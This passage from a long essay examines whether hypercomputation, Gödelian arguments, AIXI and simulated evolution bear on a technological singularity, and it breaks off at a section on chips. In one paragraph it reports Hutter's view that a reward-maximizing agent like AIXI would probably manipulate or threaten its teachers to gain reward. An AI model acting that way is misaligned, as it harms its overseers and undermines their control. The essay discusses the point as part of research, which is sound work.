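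If the program eventually stops, the only consistent possibility is that the loop contains the complete record with certainty, because any probability of an unfinished record would keep passing to the finished one and never return. If the program never stops, the consistent probabilities are 1/2 for a record of one step, 1/4 for two steps, 1/8 for three, and so on. Reading the record once is therefore enough to tell whether the program stops.

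This works only if the loop can hold a record of any length. Aaronson and John Watrous had earlier studied loops whose capacity grows only modestly (polynomially) with the size of the problem. They found that a computer with such a loop could quickly solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though the ordinary computer might take an enormous time. So a time loop of limited size might make a computer much faster, but it would not make it a hypercomputer.

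### Davis's objections

The logician Martin Davis thought that much of the literature amounted to the simple observation that a machine with uncomputable inputs can produce uncomputable outputs. This is a strong objection to Siegelmann's networks, where the weight already contains the answers, and to any oracle that someone merely assumes. It does not apply to the Zeno machine, the black hole or the time loop. Each starts with a finite description and, as Ord says of infinite computation in general, gains its power by working out every consequence of what it already has.

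For those cases Davis had a different argument, about the burden of proof. Ord had written that he saw no more reason to reject hypercomputation than people had to reject curved space before general relativity showed that space is curved. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, Davis (2004) did not deny that the universe might permit hypercomputation, but he argued that Turing's model covers every device built according to the laws of physics as we understand them, so going beyond it would take an "astounding" discovery. His example was the idea that a finite observer could see an infinite time pass near a black hole. The two men disagreed more about how much attention an unsupported possibility deserves than about what is possible. Davis seems to have the better case on that question, because Ord's comparison uses a theory that experiments later confirmed, and no experiment yet points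 towards hypercomputation.

Testing the machine would also be a problem. *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (Davis, 2006) describes a hypothetical case in which engineers unveil the first hypercomputer and guarantee that the numbers it prints are uncomputable. Observers could only see finitely many of them. Any finite list is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences as well as uncomputable ones, and an ordinary computer with the list in its memory could have printed it.

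Ord accepts that we could not check all the machine's answers, but says we could trust them if our best physical theory predicted they would be right. After all, we trust a pocket calculator on sums that nobody has checked. Chow (2004), who largely agrees with Davis, adds in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* that even counting the marbles in a jar depends on physical assumptions.

This reply shows that a lack of complete testing is not a decisive objection, but a hypercomputer still differs from a calculator. Engineers have tested the theory behind a calculator at the voltages and speeds at which calculators work. A hypercomputer would depend on some theory holding exactly, through infinitely many steps or to infinitely many digits, and no experiment can test that. Some of its answers would also be harder to check than others. If it correctly answered that a program stops, running the program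 would eventually confirm this. If it answered that a program never stops, running the program could prove the answer wrong but never confirm it.

### How fast can matter compute?

Known physics puts limits on both speed and memory. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Every logical operation involves such a change, so

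operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this to a one-kilogram computer. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

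For a Zeno machine, the formula means that each step needs at least twice as much energy as the last. If the first step takes a second, the 170th step alone needs more energy than a kilogram of mass contains. By then the steps would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and physicists do not yet have the theory of quantum gravity they would need to describe them. If the formula did hold at every scale, infinitely many steps would need infinite energy.

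Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits the memory of a sphere of radius R that contains energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates that such a computer could store much less, about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

A finite memory matters as much as a finite speed. A machine with N bits has at most 2^N different states. If it follows fixed rules without outside input and is still running after 2^N steps, it has repeated a state and will go round the same cycle for ever. A Turing machine with enough time and tape could therefore work out everything the N-bit machine will ever do. Defenders of hypercomputation can fairly reply that no real computer has a Turing machine's unlimited tape either, but any ordinary calculation that finishes uses only a finite amount of tape. The proposals above need an actual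 infinity of steps, digits or storage to work for every program.

Lloyd does not expect anyone to reach his limit on speed. The computer's memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Computing need not produce heat in principle, but correcting errors does. To avoid overheating, the machine could make no more than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations, and even then it would take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a computer using ordinary atoms as memory could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit for the one-kilogram computer further, by a factor of about a thousand if it works in parallel and a billion if it works in series.

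These limits depend on current theories. Ord warns against treating "impossible according to our best theories" as simply impossible, since Newton's physics was wrong both about what was possible and about what was impossible. That is a good reason not to claim certainty, but a future theory could as easily tighten the limits as remove them.

### What this means for the two kinds of singularity

Yudkowsky's machine generations take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, halving each time like the steps of a Zeno machine. If infinitely many generations fitted into four years, a program that moved to each new machine as it appeared could complete infinitely many steps. It could search every case for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and settle the question in four years, provided something still existed to read the result. A strict singularity in speed would therefore amount to hypercomputation,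 and anyone who thinks hypercomputation is physically impossible has to reject such a singularity. In Solomonoff's model, the number of machines becomes infinite instead of their speed, but infinitely many machines would also need infinite energy.

But the limits are a long way off. Suppose the series starts with a one-kilogram computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the scale of a current AI chip. The series would reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter after about 83 doublings, with 10⁻¹⁷ seconds of the four years left. Practical obstacles such as heat, manufacturing and the difficulty of the research would almost certainly stop it much earlier.

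The moderate singularity needs only a small part of this range and no hypercomputation. Chalmers's combined case shortened a century of steady improvement to less than five years with only seven doublings.

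## Does the human mind compute what no computer can?

If people can compute things that no Turing machine can, the moderate singularity requires hypercomputation, and the argument from faster computing fails at its second premise. The best-known argument that people can do this starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, then G would be false, and F could also prove that G was false, because basic arithmetic is enough to check proofs in F. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

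The philosopher John Lucas argued from this in 1961 that minds are not machines, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning about arithmetic is the work of a Turing machine. Then some formal system F proves exactly the statements that the mathematician can establish.

2. The mathematician reasons correctly, so F is consistent.

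3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its sentence G.

4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true.

5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts step 1. So no Turing machine does what the mathematician does.

The standard reply is that step 4 does not follow. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that much too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also establish that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the mathematician's reasoning is F, it cannot establish F's consistency either, and the contradiction does not arise.

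Mathematicians make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them. A program that reproduced a mathematician's brain would also be enormous. The mathematician might not recognize it as a description of their own reasoning, and could not check that it never led to a contradiction.

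The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the same point without mathematics by putting this sentence to Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas is consistent, the sentence is true and he cannot assert it. Everyone else can, but this does not show that they have a more powerful kind of mind than Lucas.

Penrose later tried to avoid the problem by assuming that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. He then derived a contradiction by also assuming that they know which formal system they are. Chalmers, who thinks that Gödelian arguments fail, replied in 1995 that assuming mathematicians know they are sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not they are machines. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, uses Turing machines directly instead of Gödel's theorem, but his proof also needs a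 "weak soundness hypothesis" about human thought, so it is open to a similar doubt.

Gödel himself argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that if human mathematical reasoning is consistent, either no machine can match it or there are truths of arithmetic that people can never establish. He favoured the first option, but his theorem does not rule out the second.

### Bringsjord's case that people hypercompute

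Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, says in a Mind Matters News interview, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), that Penrose's argument fails but that Penrose is "fundamentally right" in his conclusion. Bringsjord's view is stronger than Penrose's. In *Superminds* (2003), he and Zenzen hold that people process information above the level of Turing machines and also have properties that no machine of any kind can have.

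Turing machines can compute only a very small part of the functions that turn whole numbers into whole numbers, because there are far more such functions than programs. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord (2009) holds that people can compute some of the rest, so no gain in speed would let an ordinary computer match people.

His evidence is that mathematicians define hypercomputers and prove theorems about them, using formal schemes that ordinary programming languages cannot directly represent. In the interview he argues similarly that algorithms are finite, so they cannot contain the infinite sets that mathematicians reason about.

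This seems to confuse reasoning about a thing with computing it. The proof that no program solves the halting problem is short and finite, and following it does not enable anyone to solve the problem. Proofs about infinite sets are also finite, and ordinary programs routinely check them. Bringsjord expects AI researchers to promise that they will someday re-express all such reasoning in a form Turing machines can process, and he is entitled to ask for more than a promise. But he would need an example of human reasoning that no finite set of rules could reproduce, and writing about infinity is not such an example.

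Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004), in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, argue that because it is mathematically possible that minds hypercompute, they do. It is hard to see how mathematical possibility could be enough. Mathematics alone does not rule out that a sealed box contains a hypercomputer, but it would be odd to conclude that it does.

### The busy-beaver argument

Bringsjord's most concrete argument uses a problem that the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The problem concerns all Turing machines that have n internal states, write only 0s and 1s, and start on a tape full of 0s. Some run for ever, and Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s left on the tape by any machine that stops. The first four values are 1, 4, 6 and 13. No program can compute Σ(n) for every n, because that program could be used to solve the halting problem.

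*A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem*, a 2006 paper by Bringsjord and seven co-authors, argues that people can compute what no Turing machine can. *Hypercomputing Minds* (Hertel, 2020), a set of slides by a supporter, states the premise that if the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n+1). People have already computed the first few values, so if the premise is true, they can eventually compute every value. No Turing machine can do this, so people would not be Turing machines.

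The argument depends on its premise, which is a strong one. If a single program could always work out Σ(n+1) from Σ(n), it could start from Σ(1) = 1 and compute every value in turn, which is impossible. No fixed method can therefore get from each value to the next without extra information. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson lists as an open problem how many bits of it each step requires. Accepting the premise means accepting that people can always find this information, however large n is, which is more or less what the argument is supposed to prove.

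The progress so far gives little support to the premise. Of the about 63 trillion machines with five states, known methods had left 1,676,482 undecided, and Hertel showed that 1,468,620 of these never stop. He calls this a "tiny step" towards confirming Bringsjord's argument, but he had a computer look for patterns on the tapes and then construct the proofs automatically. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed that Σ(5) is 4,098. Ordinary programs, which a Turing machine could run, again did much of the work, and software checked the proof.

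The busy-beaver number, in the version Aaronson uses, is the longest run of any n-state machine that eventually stops. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, he describes a 7,918-state machine built by his student Adam Yedidia. The usual axioms of set theory cannot settle whether this machine stops, provided that certain axioms are consistent. Anyone who knew the busy-beaver number for 7,918 states could settle the question by running the machine for that many steps. So the usual axioms cannot yield that number, and mathematicians would have to adopt new ones to find it.

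Bringsjord expects mathematicians to invent new axioms, but they would have to choose correct ones every time, forever, and know that they had done so. Lucas's argument failed on an easier form of this problem. The mathematicians would also need unlimited memory. Gödel suggested that the number of distinct states a mind can be in might grow without limit as the mind develops, but nobody has shown how this could happen in a brain of fixed size during a finite life. The 2006 paper describes its argument as "intended to be formidable, not conclusive", but the premise looks too close to the conclusion for the argument to be formidable.

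### Can a machine build a machine of a higher class?

Bringsjord has another argument against the singularity, based on computability theory, which sorts machines into classes by the functions they can compute. In the interview, he says elementary theorems show that a machine cannot create one in a higher class. In Good's scenario each generation of machines creates the next, so every generation would stay in the same class as the first. Only their speed could increase, and speed is not intelligence, since people don't admire Aristotle for how quickly he worked.

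Bringsjord is right that any program a Turing machine writes for itself, or for another ordinary computer, will compute only what Turing machines can compute. But Chalmers replies that intelligence does not depend on computational class. If human brains are no more powerful than Turing machines, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that class.

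This reply seems decisive. Bringsjord treats a higher computational class and greater speed as the only possible improvements, which leaves out better algorithms, more knowledge and better judgement about what to work on. A beginner's chess program and a champion's can run on the same computer at the same speed. No finite amount of intelligent behaviour requires a higher class. A list of every question that a person could be asked in a lifetime, with the best possible answer to each, would be very long but finite, so a Turing machine could store it and look up the answers. Nobody could build such a machine, and somebody would first have to know the answers, but the example shows that computational class matters only over infinitely many cases. A singularity does not need machines that are better than people at infinitely many things.

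Chalmers also questions the claim about creation. The theorems cover a machine limited to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could observe and manipulate uncomputable processes in nature might assemble a device that used them. Its instructions for building the device would be a finite text, and for any finite text there is a Turing machine that prints it. If physics allows hypercomputers at all, computability theory does not rule out an ordinary computer designing one.

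### If the brain does hypercompute

Even if Penrose and Bringsjord are right about people, the conclusion that machines can never match them needs another premise, that machines cannot use whatever the brain uses. Chalmers's reply that an artificial mind need not be a classical computer applies here, since even Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system that depends on certain non-algorithmic quantum processes. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers adds that Bringsjord assumes without argument that AI developers have only Turing-level resources. That assumption is hard to defend if people are natural systems that exceed that level.

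The reply is a better defence of the possibility of an artificial mind than of any argument from faster computers. Somebody would have to discover the uncomputable process, learn to control it and build a new kind of device, and nobody could say how long that would take. So Vinge could reasonably list Penrose's arguments among the reasons a singularity might never happen. Even without such a device, two of Vinge's four routes would remain at least partly open, because biological improvement of the brain and close links between people and computers both keep the human brain and anything special about it.

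*Superminds* goes further and argues that people have properties no machine can have, not even a hypercomputer. In the interview, Bringsjord gives consciousness as one example. Even if that were true, machines without conscious experience might still be better than people at designing machines, which is all that Good's loop requires.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of thought is uncomputable. Turing's proof about the halting problem convinced practically everyone who studied it, but no proof about the mind has won similar acceptance. Rapaport wrote his case as one side of a proposed debate book, with Bringsjord on the other.

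Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough to build a general AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show at most that the task is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques.

The lack of an accepted proof that thought is uncomputable does not show that it is computable, and Rapaport claims only that it probably is. But known physics also suggests that thought is computable. Nobody has found a physical process that performs a useful uncomputable task under laboratory conditions, so it would be surprising if warm, noisy brain tissue did.

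### What AI mathematics can tell us

Bringsjord also relied on the more ordinary evidence of what machines had failed to do. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord argue that believers in the singularity have neither proof nor observation on their side and so rely on faith. They add that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language. In the 2022 interview, Bringsjord says that a machine would have no chance with a novel problem, such as how many more apples two people with three and five apples need to reach the seventh prime number. (The seventh prime is 17, so they need nine.) He says the same about turning a new sentence into a coherent 500-word story, but current chatbots routinely do both tasks.

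He also says that AI has never made a meaningful contribution to mathematics alongside people, which was already doubtful when he said it. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In 2025 Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, to study how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. By late 2026 AI systems had also written proofs of new research results, some in a form that software can check line by line.

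These results badly weaken the claim that computers cannot do research mathematics. Bringsjord argues in the interview that after enough failures we should infer that AI faces a fundamental barrier. By the same reasoning, successes must count as evidence against one. He could still reply that the new proofs are not truly creative, because he requires a work that nothing earlier anticipated, produced in a way the system's designers cannot explain. But few human proofs would meet the first condition.

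The results cannot refute the claim that people have some uncomputable ability. An ordinary program that searched through all possible proofs would eventually find every theorem that mathematicians have ever proved from the usual axioms. The recent systems have changed only how many theorems a machine can find in a practical amount of time. The human record is also no evidence that people hypercompute, because it is a finite list that an ordinary computer could have printed. Davis made the same point about the numbers from an imagined hypercomputer.

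Better evidence would be a person who could consistently tell which programs eventually stop, even as the programs got longer and every known method failed. No mathematician has shown this ability. Even if one did, machines without it might still be able to do the research that an intelligence explosion requires.

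## Would unlimited computing power be enough for intelligence?

With unlimited computing power, a machine could play perfect chess by working through every possible game. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, contrast this with predicting the stock market, driving a car or babysitting a nephew, where nobody can give the machine a complete set of rules. In those tasks, the machine has to learn how its surroundings work as well as calculate what to do.

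Two mathematical theories describe how a machine with unlimited computing power could act intelligently. Solomonoff induction predicts what will happen next. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses similar predictions to choose actions. If these theories are right, a large enough computer could in principle be intelligent without the clever algorithms that AI researchers have spent decades looking for.

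### Predicting with every possible program

Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964, two decades before his equations for a speed explosion. It treats observations as a string of 0s and 1s printed by an unknown program. To predict the next bit, the method considers every possible program and discards those whose output contradicts the string so far. It then combines the predictions of the remaining programs, giving a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

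This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. After the string 0101010101, one surviving program repeats 01 for ever, and another repeats it five times and then prints only 1s. If the extra instruction takes ten bits, the second program has about a thousandth of the first one's weight. The theory therefore gives more weight to simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones.

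If a program of k bits is printing the string, Solomonoff induction will make at most k wrong predictions, even if the string never ends. Each time the weighted vote is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit are eliminated, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2⁻ᵏ, because the true program is never eliminated, so it can halve at most k times. For a 400-bit program, which is about as long as 50 characters of text, Solomonoff induction would make at most 400 mistakes in predicting everything the program ever prints.

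A similar bound holds when the true program gives only the probability of each bit. Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, explains that if the program is k bits long, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about (k ln 2)/2. For a 400-bit program, this expected sum is at most about 139 over an endless string, so the predictions must eventually become almost perfect.

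No ordinary computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and finding out whether they will ever print the next bit means solving the halting problem.

### From prediction to action

AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its aim is to make the total reward over its lifetime as large as possible. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole definition into one line of mathematics, which amounts to this:

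1. Consider every program that could be the agent's environment. Such a program takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards.

2. Give each program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits.

3. Discard every program that would have returned different observations or rewards in response to the actions so far.

4. For each action now available, work out the total future reward under each remaining program and take the weighted average, assuming that the agent also makes the best choices later.

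5. Take the action with the highest average, and repeat.

When only one action is left to take, the score of an action a is

score(a) = Σ 2^(−length of q) × r(q, a)

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q, and r(q, a) is the reward that q returns for a. Suppose the choice is between two levers and only two programs remain. In the 10-bit program, the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays nothing. In the 12-bit program, the left lever pays nothing and the right lever pays 10. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 80%. The left lever is worth 0.8 on average and the right lever is worth 2, so AIXI pulls the right lever, even though it will probably get nothing.

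Hutter argues that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, because it could learn any task that anything can learn. He also calls it more a definition than an algorithm, and Leike and Hutter prove, with an argument similar to Turing's, that no computer program can be AIXI. If AIXI were a program, somebody could write an environment that runs the same program and gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program does. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI gives it some weight from the start. As the zeros continue, AIXI learns to expect almost no reward from carrying on, and eventually it expects more from doing something different. AIXI would then have to depart from its own program, which is impossible.

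On the usual definition of AIXI, a computer cannot even approximate it by running for longer and longer and revising its choice until it settles on the right one. Leike and Hutter showed this in 2015, three years after Hutter wrote that such an approximation was possible. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can confirm an exact tie. Another is that the usual definition counts rewards only in futures that go on for ever.

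Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by counting rewards even if the environment ends, and by accepting any action whose value is within a chosen margin of the best. The margin can be as small as we like. An ordinary computer can then find a suitable action if it runs long enough, but it has no way to determine when it has run long enough. A hypercomputer that solved the halting problem could find a nearly optimal action and confirm that it was nearly optimal. Exact AIXI might need one of the stronger oracles that answer questions about machines with oracles.

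### Why a faster computer barely helps

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also presents AIXItl, a version that a real computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. These programs are candidate decision-makers, not models of the environment. Each one recommends an action and estimates the reward it can achieve. AIXItl admits only the programs that it can prove never overestimate this reward, runs them all, and follows the one with the highest estimate.

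Each decision takes roughly t × 2ˡ steps. If l is 1,000, enough for 125 characters of text, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs to try. Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer would need about 2 × 10²⁵⁰ seconds to try them all, even if each trial took a single operation. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Doubling the computer's speed lets it try programs one bit longer in the same time, so a millionfold speedup would add only 20 bits, or two and a half characters.

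Solomonoff induction has the same problem. Levin search, a standard way to approximate it, runs all candidate programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. Özkural estimates that finding a 400-bit program this way would take about 2⁴⁰⁰ times as long as running it, which he calls impossible in the observed universe.

Knowledge from earlier problems shortens a search far more effectively than faster computers do. In the best case, if an old solution supplies b bits of the new one, the new search is 2ᵇ times as fast. Twenty bits can therefore save as much time as a computer a million times as fast. Özkural tested this on six simple problems, each requiring his system to work out a function from examples. The system took 245 seconds when it learned from each solution and 7,150 seconds when it did not. To find the fourth power of a number, it reused its earlier solution for squaring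 and applied it twice.

Other researchers have made AIXI practical by giving up most of its generality. Hutter describes one program that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It considers a limited family of models instead of all programs, and samples possible futures instead of examining every one. This was impressive for a single program at the time, but it depended on these shortcuts, so it provides little evidence about what brute force could achieve.

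### What computing power does not supply

Even with infinite computing power, AIXI would still depend on its starting assumptions. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language determines the weights. This matters little for pure prediction, because changing the language adds only a constant to the bound on errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI.

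They start with any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing". They then construct a language that gives a very large weight to a world that looks normal as long as the agent obeys the rule, but where all later rewards are zero if the agent breaks it. An AIXI that uses this language obeys the rule unless it already expects obedience to bring almost no reward. It never tests the threat, so it never learns that the threat is false. In one of their examples, such an agent predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. More computing power cannot help, because the agent already has an infinite amount.

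One could object that no sensible designer would choose such a language. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Even if a short program had to be able to translate it into some standard language, somebody would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more, which can overcome a bad starting point, but the exploring agent they discuss sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. So their result gives little reason to think that a sensibly designed agent would be stupid. It does show that somebody has to supply reasonable assumptions, because computing power cannot replace them.

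An agent also needs observations. If two programs fit everything it has seen but make different predictions about what comes next, no amount of calculation will show which is right. Nor would unlimited computing power reveal a randomly chosen lock combination. The agent would need a clue or would have to try combinations on the lock. Solomonoff's bound on errors also depends on observations, because they rule out the true program's competitors only by contradicting them. Hutter compares AIXI to an animal born with a universal brain and essentially no knowledge of the world. He says a robot with such a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

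The teacher would also have to supply the goal, since AIXI maximizes whatever reward it receives. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubts that anyone can define rationality without a goal. A program that prints one true statement after another reasons correctly, but it isn't very intelligent if it never selects or uses any of them. A reward also doesn't guarantee the behaviour the teacher wants. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and extra computing power would only help it find ways to do so.

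The last missing element is an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. AIXI exchanges actions and observations with its environment but does its calculations outside it, whereas a real computer uses electricity, produces heat and can break. AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour, so none of its models exactly describes a world that contains AIXI. AIXItl has a similar limitation, because it takes far more steps than any program it considers.

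This omission matters for Good's argument, since a machine that redesigns itself has to treat its own hardware and software as things it can change. Hutter expects limited versions of AIXI to improve themselves, because this would increase their reward. That seems plausible, but the theory doesn't explain how they would do it. Hutter leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware even in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself.

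### Is there a most intelligent agent?

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the average reward it would earn across all environments, weighted toward simpler ones. The score lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. If this is a good measure, intelligence has an upper bound, which at first seems to make an intelligence explosion impossible.

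Hutter uses tic-tac-toe to show how such a bound can arise. Perfect play is easy to learn and cannot be improved on, so a world containing only tic-tac-toe could have a speed explosion but no intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an enormous amount of computing, so chess programs could keep improving for a very long time without reaching the limit.

But whether progress looks explosive depends partly on the scale. Suppose perfect chess scores 1, and the best program's score I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. If the same programs are scored by 1/(1 − I) instead, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The score becomes infinite at the end of the year, although the programs play exactly as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because going from 0.998 to 0.999 is only a slight improvement. He adds that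 a slight advantage could still be decisive if agents compete and the winner takes all, as a split second can decide a race.

The bound would rule out a singularity only if humans were already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are, though he cannot exclude it. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with us. We can't settle the matter with the measure, because its scores, like AIXI's weights, depend on the choice of language. Leike and Hutter show that for any AIXI there is another language that gives it a score close to zero, and that some language gives a policy of doing nothing almost the highest possible score.

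They also prove that, in any language, some ordinary program comes as close as we like to AIXI's score. The program only has to store what AIXI would do in enough of the early cycles, because later rewards count for very little. Near-perfect intelligence on this measure therefore does not require hypercomputation.

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence, and that even a perfect reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. This is a reason not to assume that every explosion would produce something like AIXI.

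### Repeating evolution on a computer

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, so perhaps a fast enough computer could do the same by simulating evolution. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate how much computation this would take by counting neurons, since a simulation would have to run the animals' brains to find out which ones worked best.

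The estimate assumes that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten allows for all other animals. The simulation has to cover a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and finish in one year. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model, 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one, and thousands of times more with more detailed models. Models that treat groups of neurons together could need as little as a thousandth of the operations of the simple one.

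Shulman and Bostrom put the total at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although their own inputs give about 10³⁴ at the low end. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer could perform 10¹⁶. They assumed that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so after a century of progress the fastest would still be about a thousand times too slow to reach 10³⁴. El Capitan, which became the fastest supercomputer in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸.

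This would take far less computation than AIXItl. At Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter, about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, a ten-tonne computer could meet even the high estimate. Known physics does not rule out the simulation, though engineers may never come close to building such a computer.

Engineers might not need to repeat all of evolution's work, because much of it had nothing to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites evolved against each other, for example, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer could leave this out, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10³⁴–10⁴⁴ operations per second, the requirement could therefore be anywhere between 10⁹, which any phone can manage, and 10³⁹. Simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings would take more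 computation. Doing so in full physical detail would be hopeless, but Shulman and Bostrom think a much simpler world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better.

The estimate is also not a minimum for building AI by other methods. Developers of current language models train them on human writing instead of repeating evolution, and that writing already contains much of what human brains and cultures have discovered.

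A more basic uncertainty is whether evolution would produce intelligence again if someone reran it. Every civilization that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence may tell us little about how likely intelligence was to evolve. If it is as rare as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a simulation of one planet would almost certainly fail, and simulating enough planets would take far more computation than even AIXItl.

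Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. On one view, the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which there are many observers like you. This multiplies the odds of the theory that intelligence evolves easily, relative to the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ theory, by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that almost no evidence from biology could outweigh this, which some people will regard as an objection to the assumption. On a rival view, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who exist. If those observers are all evolved intelligent beings, the mere fact that humans evolved favours neither theory.

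On the rival view, the evidence has to come from animals outside the human line, since nothing guaranteed that we would find intelligence there. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, tool use and complex behaviour separately. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently of humans. These cases make it less likely that such abilities depended on extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so they aren't evidence of how hard neurons were to evolve, and none of them has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence should make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible, but that intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve.

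## Where could a sudden large jump in speed come from?

A computer that repeated evolution, or searched through programs as AIXItl does, would probably need far more operations than any present machine can perform. Better chips, quantum computers, a fast algorithm for hard problems or better machine-learning algorithms might close part of the gap. They differ in how large a gain they could bring and how quickly it would arrive.

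### Chips

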